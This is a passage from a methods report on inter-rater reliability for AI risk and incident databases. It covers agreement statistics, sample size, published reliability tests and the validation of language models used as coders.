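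Other people have drawn up different versions. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes one by Douglas Altman as preferable. Altman's version uses the same boundaries but calls the bottom band poor and the top one very good. Users can't tell from either set of adjectives what they can safely do with the codes.

The scale is also meant for kappa. Ana and Ben's agreement on the rare subdomain would count as "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1.

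Content analysts more often use Krippendorff's cut-offs, which date from his 1980 textbook. Under these cut-offs, analysts rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and reject anything lower. The cut-offs are at least tied to a decision about how to use the data, but they are still conventions. An alpha of 0.79 isn't meaningfully worse than 0.81, and the right minimum depends on what the codes are for. Someone browsing for examples of privacy risks can tolerate many more errors than a regulator comparing two subdomains that differ by one percentage point.

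In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) propose working out the threshold for acceptable agreement separately for each task. They took 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video and added different amounts of systematic and random error to simulate 4,900 evaluators. This let them relate a level of agreement to a level of error. The maintainers of a risk database could similarly add errors to its codes and find the lowest agreement at which the published percentages stay accurate enough.

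### Confidence intervals and sample size

A coefficient from 100 entries estimates the value the team would get by double-coding the whole database, and a 95 percent confidence interval gives a plausible range for that value. The standard formula gives an interval for kappa of 0.84 to 1.00 for the balanced table and roughly −0.18 to 0.81 for the rare one. The second interval is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement.

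The standard formula is crude when the counts are so small, so many researchers use bootstrapping instead. They draw 100 entries at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the coefficient for this new sample, repeat the process thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results. In 37 percent of these samples from the rare table, the single entry that Ana and Ben both marked yes would be missing and kappa would be zero or lower, so the bootstrap leads to the same conclusion as the formula.

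In Hayes and Krippendorff's election example, alpha was 0.76, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They used bootstrapping to estimate a probability of about 1 percent that the true value was below 0.70, and 95 percent that it was below 0.80. A team that needed 0.80 could have concluded from this that its agreement was probably too low. However, they resampled pairs of judgements instead of whole articles. Several pairs can come from one difficult article, so the true interval is probably wider.

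Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a widely used formula for the variance of Fleiss's kappa isn't valid for confidence intervals. The statistics package SPSS included this formula.

The sample size should depend on what the team wants to find out. If two coders agree on about 80 percent of entries, a random sample of 100 gives the overall agreement rate to within about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 4. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, used a published table to determine that it needed 59 cases to test agreement against a kappa of 0.50.

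A sample of 59 entries would be nearly useless for measuring agreement on a rare subdomain. If the subdomain holds 1 percent of entries, the sample has a 55 percent chance of containing none of them. A team would have to draw 3,000 entries at random to expect 30 from that subdomain, but the Repository has only 1,725.

The practical solution is to double-code every entry that the original coder put in the rare subdomain. For AI welfare and rights, that is at most 17 entries, perhaps an hour's work. The second coder also needs entries that the original coder may have missed, which the team could find by searching for words like "sentience" or "moral status", and a random selection of the rest. The second coder shouldn't know which group an entry came from. Rare entries are heavily overrepresented in this sample, so the team has to weight the results before calculating a coefficient for the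 whole database.

### Entries with more than one code

If a database allows several subdomains per entry, two coders can agree in part. For the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, Ana might record false information (3.1) and overreliance (5.1), while Ben records false information and unreliable performance (7.3). Counting this as complete disagreement would ignore the subdomain they share, and there are several ways to give partial credit.

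Menzner and Leidner use Hamming agreement, the share of all possible labels on which two coders make the same decision. Ana and Ben differ on two of the 24 subdomains, so they agree on 22 / 24, or 92 percent. The Jaccard index leaves out labels that neither coder chose. It divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one chose, which gives 1 / 3 for Ana and Ben. MASI, a measure by the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau, multiplies the Jaccard index by 2/3 if one coder chose all of the other's labels plus at least one more, and by 1/3 if the sets overlap but each coder chose a label the other didn't.

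| Ana's codes | Ben's codes | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 5.1 | 3.1, 5.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.1, 5.1 | 3.1 | 96% | 50% | 33% |
| 3.1, 5.1 | 3.1, 7.3 | 92% | 33% | 11% |
| 3.1 | 7.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the coders chose no subdomains in common, yet Hamming agreement is 92 percent because both left the other 22 blank. This is the rare-category problem again. Menzner and Leidner note that blanks can be informative, as when an aircraft engineer checks a long list of possible defects and leaves most boxes empty. A risk coder is unlikely to consider all 24 subdomains that carefully for every entry, so Jaccard or MASI is usually a better measure.

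These measures don't correct for chance, but any of them can serve as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha, which does. The choice of correction matters as much as it does for single codes. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three people labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. Their Hamming agreement was 91 percent, which became 0.23 when corrected with Scott's model of chance and 0.90 with AC1's. Removing the 20 types that the annotators never used left the Scott figure unchanged but cut AC1 to 0.65.

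Subdomains also belong to domains, so a team may want to treat a confusion between 7.1 and 7.2 as less serious than one between 3.1 and 4.1. It could count a disagreement within a domain as half a disagreement and one between domains as a full disagreement, then calculate alpha with those weights. The half weight is arbitrary, so the team should choose it before coding starts and also publish the unweighted result.

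## What reliability tests of AI risk and incident categories have found

No published test seems to measure how consistently people assign risks to the AI Risk Repository's categories. The team has reported two checks on agreement, but both concern an earlier step, choosing the documents.

Slattery and colleagues report that, before screening began, two members of their team separately judged the same 23 randomly selected records and agreed on 21 (91 percent). Later, one person read the full text of the 91 remaining documents, and a second person read 10 percent of them, or about nine. The two agreed on every document they both read.

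These samples are small. For 21 matches out of 23, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is 72 to 99 percent. For nine out of nine, it is 66 to 100 percent.

The first check is also weaker than it looks, because almost any two people would agree on most search results. Only 91 of the 17,288 records reached the full-text stage, about one in 190, so a random batch of 23 would most likely contain no relevant records. Two people who rejected every record without reading it would have agreed on all 23. The two records the reviewers disagreed on may have been the only ones either wanted to keep. The full-text check is smaller but gives better evidence, because nearly half of those documents qualified. Two people guessing at random would agree on all nine documents about once in 500 attempts.

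The reviewers then screened titles and abstracts separately, so the team could probably calculate agreement over thousands of decisions, though still only about which documents to include.

### Outside uses of the Repository's categories

Other researchers have adopted the Repository's categories, but doing so doesn't test their reliability. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the Repository's risks with the risks developers describe in their model documentation and with reported incidents. It used the Repository's existing labels, so any miscoded entry carried over into the comparison.

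*RiskNet* (2026) applies a version of both taxonomies to AI incidents in the news. Its version has 25 subdomains instead of 24 and drops "Other" from the causal questions, leaving two answers to each. A coder must choose between human and AI even when the article doesn't say who caused the harm. Agreement on this scheme would therefore be weak evidence of agreement on the original, where up to 30 percent of entries are coded "Other" on a causal question.

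Tests on incidents are only a rough guide to how people would code the Repository, because an incident report usually describes what happened and to whom, whereas a Repository entry may be a short phrase about something that could happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether people can adapt risk taxonomies to events that have already happened. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, hosts several taxonomies, including the Repository's. The database's founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

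The closest thing to an outside test involves a related MIT taxonomy, which classifies ways of reducing AI risks rather than the risks themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extended this taxonomy to 32 subcategories to cover how companies, courts and governments respond to AI incidents. Two people labelled 300 records without seeing each other's labels, and their overall kappa was 0.76.

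The overall figure was 0.76, but kappa varied widely between subcategories. It was 0.91 for actions by courts and law enforcement, probably because the definition depends on who acted, which news articles about lawsuits or arrests nearly always report. For one rare subcategory, kappa was 0.17, although the two annotators gave the same answer on 97 percent of records. If both judged all 300 records, these figures are consistent with their agreeing on one example of the subcategory and disagreeing on nine other records.

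### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better tests of AI harm categories. The team coded 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. Two members coded the incidents independently, and the team calculated agreement on a random sample of 150, using the codes from before the two discussed their differences.

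| What they coded | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode (what went wrong) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether the harm was a plausible worst case | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

Choosing a category of harm can be difficult even when the facts are clear. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as harm to the student's autonomy because there was no physical injury, but another coder could reasonably have chosen psychological harm.

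For failure modes, the coders had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules, and improper use from malicious use. For example, Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The team coded this as a violation of contextual norms, but a coder who believed the chatbot also broke a child-safety law might have coded it as a failure to comply with rules.

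The study's alpha of 0.67 is too low to show that malicious use, the main failure in 228 incidents, was more common than non-compliance, the main failure in 227. But both of the difficult boundaries lie within larger groups of failure modes. If a coder confuses norm violations with non-compliance, the incident still counts as a failure in how people deployed or governed the system. The finding that this group is much larger than technical failures of the model, with 779 incidents against 196, is therefore probably more reliable than the alpha suggests.

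Jiao and colleagues are suitably cautious about their results, noting that agreement of 0.67 supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standards and describing every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. The main gap is in the evidence on rare categories. Five of the 11 categories of harm to individual children have fewer than ten incidents each in the entire dataset, so a random sample of 150 would contain about one incident from each, or none.

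The study follows the approach of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, in which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by harm, cause and victim. Two authors trained together on a random 10 percent, then coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle every disagreement. Their description of the procedure includes no agreement coefficient. Having two people code every incident is a stronger safeguard than the Repository's single coder, but readers can't tell how often the two disagreed before discussion. The meetings would also have made the coders agree more on later incidents than on earlier ones.

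When a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision and that the user suffered greatly. Jiao and colleagues used a similar idea for their worst-case flags, which had the lowest agreement of anything they measured. This isn't surprising, since coders have very little text to guide their guesses about what might have happened.

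### Very high scores from small samples

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety failures, and asked an engineer at Meta to classify 20 of them. The engineer received only the definitions and a description of each incident, with no examples or prior discussion. The two agreed on all 20, which gives a kappa of 1.00.

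This design is good in several respects, but the sample is small. Agreement on all 20 incidents is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83 percent, or a kappa of about 0.79. The uncertainty is far greater for individual classes, because the sample averaged only four incidents for each of five classes, and four matches out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40 percent. The sample excluded the sixth class, operational failures, because Bajaj had no real incidents for it, only invented composites.

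The test was probably also easier than most. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper about similar failures, so the result may not apply to people new to the subject. The descriptions came from Bajaj's own dataset, and someone who has already chosen a class can easily write a summary that stresses the facts behind that choice. A simple keyword search of the descriptions matched Bajaj's classes for 49 of the 50 incidents, although Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same incidents.

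Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. They revised their rulebook after a pilot, and five engineers divided up the incidents. The team then relabelled 31 incidents chosen at random and reported about 90 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

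Those two figures don't fit together well. About 60 percent of the incidents were in one of the four categories and 20 percent in another. With shares like these, 28 matches out of 31, or 90 percent, would give a kappa of about 0.83, while 29 matches would give 0.89. A single incident could account for the discrepancy, so the second decimal place of kappa means little in a sample this small.

Under another rule in the rulebook, if an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in its summary. Following this rule takes hardly any judgement, so it should raise agreement between coders. It doesn't make the code more accurate, because the first cause in a summary may not be the most important one.

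In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures by AI coding assistants, newly trained coders labelled two sets of problem reports from the software site GitHub. Their agreement with the lead author's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on 30 reports and 1.00 on 39. This is decent evidence that people can learn to apply the categories as the lead author does, but weaker evidence that somebody with only the written definitions would do the same.

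| Study | Who coded | Items tested | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Two annotators | 300 | 0.76 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two team members | 150 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* | Trained coders and the lead author | 30 and 39 | 0.93 and 1.00 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Engineers using the team's rulebook | 31 | 0.89 |
| Bajaj | The author and one outsider | 20 | 1.00 |

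The tests with at least 150 items gave scores between 0.58 and 0.76, while those with fewer than 40 all gave 0.89 or more. Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because a small sample makes a score less certain but doesn't raise it on average. Bajaj used six classes and Ranganathan and colleagues used four, and choosing among so few is much easier than choosing among 32. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a quick test when it goes well. Since the Repository has 24 subdomains and many vaguely worded entries, a first test of its Domain Taxonomy would probably score closer to the two larger studies.

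### Earlier harm taxonomies

Teams that built earlier AI harm taxonomies learned a lot about disagreement between annotators but reported few usable figures on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, designed a taxonomy for the AI Incident Database partly to reduce these differences. For example, it counts a harm as "tangible" only if it involves observable injury, loss or damage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

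Another taxonomy came from volunteers working with AIAAIC, which runs a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine types of harm, divided into 69 more specific ones. Between February and April 2024, the volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the volunteers used disagreements to improve the definitions from week to week.

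Abercrombie and colleagues describe this process without giving the alpha values. They expected alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved and planned to use it to measure progress. But alpha could also rise because the volunteers were learning one another's habits. Testing the taxonomy with newcomers could have separated the two effects, but nobody outside the working group had tested it when the paper came out.

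*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of its authors tagged five incidents, and their agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Five incidents are far too few to establish how reliable the taxonomy is. The three authors disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Clearer guidelines may help, as the paper suggests, but so might choosing coders who know the subject.

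### Accident causes and software flaws

Researchers in aviation and computer security have studied agreement on similar categories for longer, and their findings are a reason not to trust a single good test result.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories, from a pilot's slip to poor decisions by senior management. Its developers, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, reported a kappa of 0.71 in a 2001 analysis of American commercial aviation accidents. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2016), Ergai, Cohen and colleagues tested it with 125 safety professionals who had just completed two days of training. The participants classified 95 causes of real industrial accidents, five for each category, and repeated the task two weeks later. The researchers, who included both developers,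 concluded that the system was reliable. Participants agreed with their own earlier choices slightly more than with one another.

Olsen and Shorrock got much worse results with the Australian Defence Force's adaptation of the system in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF Safety Classification System* (2010). They ran three studies at an air traffic control unit. One compared many coders' decisions on two incident reports, another compared one coder's decisions with the original analysts' on a larger set of reports, and the third compared four coders' decisions with their own from months before. Agreement was low in all three, for the broad categories as well as the detailed ones. Olsen and Shorrock thought the categories, the military's changes to them and the working conditions could all have contributed.

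These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. People who have just attended a workshop and are given causes already separated have an easier task than staff who classify reports as part of their normal work. Most of the Repository's users would be in a similar position to the staff, or a worse one, because there is no workshop for them.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs the user to click on something, and a formula turns the answers into the score, so different analysts should reach the same result. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that users answered some of the questions inconsistently even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 participants rated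 the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68 percent of them changed their severity ratings.

Many analysts were confused by a question called Scope, which asked whether a flaw in one component could affect resources beyond it. The organisation that maintains CVSS dropped the question from version 4.0 in 2023. The organisation could identify the problem because analysts record each answer separately. Coders using the Repository's Causal Taxonomy also record each answer separately, so a test could show, for example, that they agree on Timing but not on Intent. The Domain Taxonomy records only the final choice, so a team would have to ask the coders why they disagreed.

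The follow-up survey also supports Belur and colleagues' advice to compare coders' decisions with their own earlier ones. If two thirds of experienced users change their ratings of familiar flaws, some disagreement between coders comes from individual coders being inconsistent, and a longer codebook may not fix that.

### Designing an informative test

A reliability test should start from a random sample of the entries that people will use, because a team that chooses its own examples will tend to pick clear ones, perhaps without noticing. The team also needs a separate sample with extra entries from the rare categories. Ergai and colleagues instead used five causes for every category, so their sample no longer resembled the usual mix of accidents.

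The coders should come from outside the team and receive only what the public gets. If they need training to agree, the team should publish the training material too. The coders should also resemble the likely users, because two government officials might disagree about the difference between misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities even if two AI safety researchers would agree.

Measuring agreement requires at least two coders, but a single pair may agree unusually often or unusually rarely. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore compares every pair of its human raters to estimate how much agreement is reasonable to expect from a language model. According to the paper, a stronger validation would need at least five people who each rate every item on a topic.

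The coders shouldn't discuss any entries until they have all finished coding, because discussing earlier entries affects how they code later ones. They should also work from the same text. If one reads only the extracted passage and another opens the source document, the test will mix differences in judgement with differences in information.

After changing the codebook, the team needs a fresh sample. Agreement can differ considerably after a revision, as it did in *HarmPot* (2024), a study of social media posts that might lead to harm offline. Three annotators rated the size of the potential harm for each of about 500 posts, and their agreement was only 0.25. The researchers then merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, and clarified their guidelines. Agreement in the second round was 0.53.

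Retesting on the same items would make this kind of improvement hard to interpret. Suppose two coders disagree on 20 of 100 entries and the team writes a rule to settle each case. The coders could then agree perfectly on the same 100 entries, because the rules were written for those entries and the coders may remember the answers. Agreement on new entries is what matters to users, and the rules will help there only where the same problems come up again.

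The Repository could run such a test with fairly little work. Two outsiders could code 400 random entries, plus extra entries from the smallest subdomains, without seeing the existing codes. At 17 entries an hour, the random sample would take each of them about three working days. The Repository could then compare the outsiders' codes with each other to test the codebook, and with the published codes to test the database. If the outsiders agreed with each other but often differed from the database, the original coders probably followed rules they never wrote down.

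## Language models as coders

Coding 400 entries would take a person about three working days, but a language model can do it in minutes. In several AI risk and incident databases, a model already assigns the categories and people check some or all of its answers. Published validation figures are decent for broad categories and poor for narrow ones. In several cases, the people whose codes were treated as correct had seen the model's codes before settling on their own.

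### How a model codes an entry

The builder writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains the definition of every category, any decision rules, perhaps some worked examples, and the passage to code. It also specifies a fixed form for the answer, such as a category number, so that a program can copy the answer into a spreadsheet. The program sends the prompt to the model for each entry, changing only the passage.

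The builder has to decide whether the model may give more than one label. *RiskNet*, the dataset of AI incidents in the news, allows several subdomains per incident but only one answer to each causal question. Jaworski and Sutton, who classified passages from company reports, had their model give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and kept every label that scored at least 0.2. With such a low threshold, a model can easily add labels that a person would leave out.

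Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some database builders therefore run each prompt several times. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, which collects risks that developers describe in their models' documentation, classified each risk three times with OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept only the categories that appeared in at least two of the three runs.

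People usually check a language model's coding. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 large companies by members of the Repository's team, searched 539 company documents for AI terms and used a language model to decide which of the 24 subdomains each matching passage acknowledged. A person then reviewed the result for each of the 4,800 combinations of company and subdomain.

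Models can also do the earlier steps, which determine how many rows a database has. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor in which models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but some of these entries were articles about a general pattern rather than a single event.

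The same paper used a model to count cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the model found 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six records described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three combined many cases, so nearly all of the estimate probably depends on how the model interpreted those three.

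In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), the MIT team compared a language model's extractions with an author's own for a database of ways to reduce AI risks. The model sometimes invented, merged or omitted mitigations, so people extracted the 831 mitigations themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this finding may be out of date, but it is a good reason to test extraction separately from coding.

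### Three runs that agree on the same mistake

A database builder who calls a model "reliable" may mean that it codes the same text the same way each time, that its codes match those of human coders, or that its codes are correct. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose a model codes each of four invented entries about armed drones three times. Its prompt lists weapons under subdomain 4.2 but omits weapon malfunctions, which belong in 7.3.

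| Entry | Three runs | Majority | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrorists could use armed drones to attack a crowd" | 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| "States may rush to deploy armed drones before their rivals do" | 6.4, 4.2, 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| "An armed drone could mistake a school bus for a tank" | 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| "In fog, an armed drone could fire on its own side" | 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

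On average, two runs agree on 83 percent of these entries, but the majority vote is right on only half of them. Voting corrected the stray 4.2 in the second row but couldn't correct the last two rows, because the model makes the same mistake in every run.

If a model gave the wrong code 20 percent of the time and its mistakes in different runs were independent, a majority vote of three runs would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If it always made its mistakes on the same entries, the majority would still be wrong 20 percent of the time. Builders can make a model's answers nearly identical across runs by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but three runs then contain little more information than one.

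Repeated runs help identify entries that a person should review. If three runs give an entry three different codes, the entry is probably ambiguous or badly covered by the definitions. Even when all three codes match, the entry still needs checking against something other than the model.

Database builders rarely have a set of correct codes, so they usually treat a person's codes as the truth and call the model's agreement with those codes "accuracy". If that person codes the grammatical subject of a sentence when the codebook asks for the cause, a model that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

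### How often models agree with people

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker applies the Repository's taxonomies to reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident for 13 types of harm. The company Arcola AI built and runs the model that does this. According to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article.

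Even with figures, that comparison could make the model look better than it is. If each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two experts will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the experts' consensus is always correct, a model that is right only 68 percent of the time will match it just as often, though the model is less accurate than either expert. A fairer test would compare both the model and a single expert with a consensus reached without that expert. The article may well do this. In the meantime, the MIT AI Risk Initiative sensibly advises users to treat trends in the tracker as indicative.

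*The AI Model Risk Catalog* reports that its language model's codes matched people's codes for 84 percent of 50 risks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 71 to 93 percent. In a larger test, which applied the same prompt to the Repository's own entries, the model's choice among the seven domains matched the team's 83 percent of the time.

This was meant to test the model, but it is also the closest thing to an independent recoding of the Repository's domains. Some of the disagreements involve entries that fit more than one domain. One entry describes "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators", which the Repository codes as system safety and the model coded as malicious use. Another says that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The Repository codes it as discrimination, and the model coded it as misinformation.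 The paper correctly argues that such mismatches aren't necessarily errors. But where several domains are defensible, a match also doesn't show that the Repository's code was the only reasonable one.

The test covered seven domains rather than 24 subdomains, and narrower categories are usually harder. *RiskNet* tested both. Its builders took 2,285 incidents that experts had labelled, trained several models on four fifths of them and tested the models on the rest. They reported accuracy and a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model finds:

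F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for the model that *RiskNet* then used on all 54,386 incidents in its collection. The F1 figures for domain and subdomain are averages that weight every category equally.

| Label | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Intent | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Timing | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 0.54 | 0.40 |
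| Domain | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Subdomain | 0.93 | 0.37 |

A gap this large between the two Timing scores means the model does badly on the less common answer. Nearly all reported incidents happen after deployment, so a model can score well by almost always choosing Post-deployment.

The accuracy of 0.93 for subdomains also overstates the model's performance, because it counts every subdomain the model correctly left blank. A program that left all 25 subdomains blank would score 0.96 if every incident had one subdomain and 0.92 if every incident had two. The F1 of 0.37 is a far better guide, and it means *RiskNet*'s counts for individual subdomains, particularly rare ones, need checking before anyone relies on them.

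Jaworski and Sutton found a similar decline in agreement from broad labels to narrow ones. They compared their model's labels with one person's for 474 passages. Average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.73 for the type of mention (such as whether a passage described a risk or the company's use of AI) but 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. They attribute much of the gap to the model listing more categories than the annotator did, many of which they considered valid. That could be true, but a study with only one annotator can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the model's labels.

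Their results for broad labels are more encouraging. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages that mentioned a risk, and wrongly labelled about 22 others as risks. But it also labelled 40 passages as describing harm that had already occurred, and all 40 labels were wrong. Jaworski and Sutton responded by reading every passage in the whole collection that the model had labelled as harm, which left only seven reports that disclosed any. Checking every such label is a good way to remove false alarms in a rare category, but it can't find cases that the model missed. The 474 passages contained no real case of harm, so they don't show how often the model misses one.

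### Checkers who see the model's answer first

People who review a model's codes tend to accept any defensible choice, just as they do when they review another person's.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* shows how much lower the error rate can look when people review a model's codes instead of coding the risks themselves. When its builders compared the model's codes with hand-made ones for 50 risks, the two differed on 16 percent. When they later reviewed the model's codes for the whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1 percent to be wrong. The catalogue had gone through more cleaning by then, but this is unlikely to have removed nearly all the disagreements. The reviewers probably accepted many codes that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

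Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations in which only some annotators saw a model's suggestions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels, and models appeared to perform better when evaluated against those labels. The annotators were crowd workers doing subjective tasks. Experts with a detailed codebook might resist suggestions more, but the codes in a risk database are often subjective too.

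The same problem affects *RiskNet*'s measure of agreement between people. A model made a first set of labels, two experts each revised them, and the experts' kappa was 0.74. Suppose two experts would agree on 60 percent of incidents when coding from scratch. If both accept the model's label for half of the incidents, their agreement rises to 80 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6), even though neither codes any better. The size of this effect in *RiskNet* is unknown. *RiskNet* also used these labels to train and test its models, so the effect matters there too.

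Jaworski and Sutton's annotator labelled the passages before the model did, which is the better order. But the team then reviewed every passage where the annotator and the model disagreed, and decided which labels were correct. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise measured agreement but will rarely lower it, because nobody rechecks the passages where both made the same mistake.

In *Unmitigated?*, a model's recommendations also determined how closely a reviewer read each document. The model screened 13,999 search results for relevant documents. A reviewer read in full the documents it recommended including but only scanned those it recommended excluding, so the reviewer was more likely to catch a wrong inclusion than a wrong exclusion.

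For the mitigation database, the model recommended a category with a reason, and an author accepted or changed it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* describes models as more useful for this than for extraction, because people reviewed every classification, but its account of the process doesn't give the share they changed. The project's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, has no agreement figures either. Even a high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because the model might be very good or the authors might be deferring to it.

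A remedy that takes little work is to have people code a random sample of entries before they can see the model's answers. Comparing their codes with the reviewed codes for the same entries would show how much the model had influenced the reviewers.

### Prompts, versions and shared errors

Some database builders use a second model to check the first. This helps less than a second person would, because models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

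A small change in the setup can also alter the codes. *RiskNet* tested Qwen3-14B with only a prompt and again after training it on labelled incidents, and its average F1 for subdomains rose from 0.05 to 0.37. Kimi K2, a much larger model, scored only 0.07 with a prompt. The prompt-only scores are surprisingly low for models that can read the definitions, and they may reflect a problem with the prompt or the required answer format. The experts may also have followed rules that weren't in the prompt and that a model could learn only from examples.

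The best model depends on the research question. In the same test, a larger trained model had an F1 of 0.58 for Timing, against 0.34 for the smaller one *RiskNet* used on its full collection, but the smaller model did better on domains. The larger model would have been more useful to someone studying risks that arise before deployment.

A database builder who revises a prompt until the model's codes match a sample of human codes needs a new sample for the final test, just as a team does after revising a codebook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes refining its prompt until the output matched an "unseen" tenth of the data. That tenth was no longer unseen after the first revision, because it had been used to tune the prompt.

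Companies also update and withdraw their models, so it may be impossible to repeat the coding a year later. Open models such as Qwen3 avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep them. If a database's maintainers change models between releases, an apparent trend could come from the new model.

The Repository's spreadsheet has been public since August 2024, so a model trained after that could also match its codes partly from memory. This probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o did well in the *Catalog*'s test, because GPT-4o first came out three months before the Repository, but it could distort any similar test today. It would be safer to test models on new source documents whose codes the team has not yet published.

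### Tests for replacing human coders

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human coders. The test requires at least three people to have coded the same items, but a fairly small sample of items is enough.

The test removes one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model code "Armed drones endanger civilians" as 4.2, and Chloe codes it as 7.3. When the test removes Chloe, the model matches both Ana and Ben while Chloe matches neither, so the result favours the model. When the test removes Ana, she and the model each match Ben but not Chloe, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

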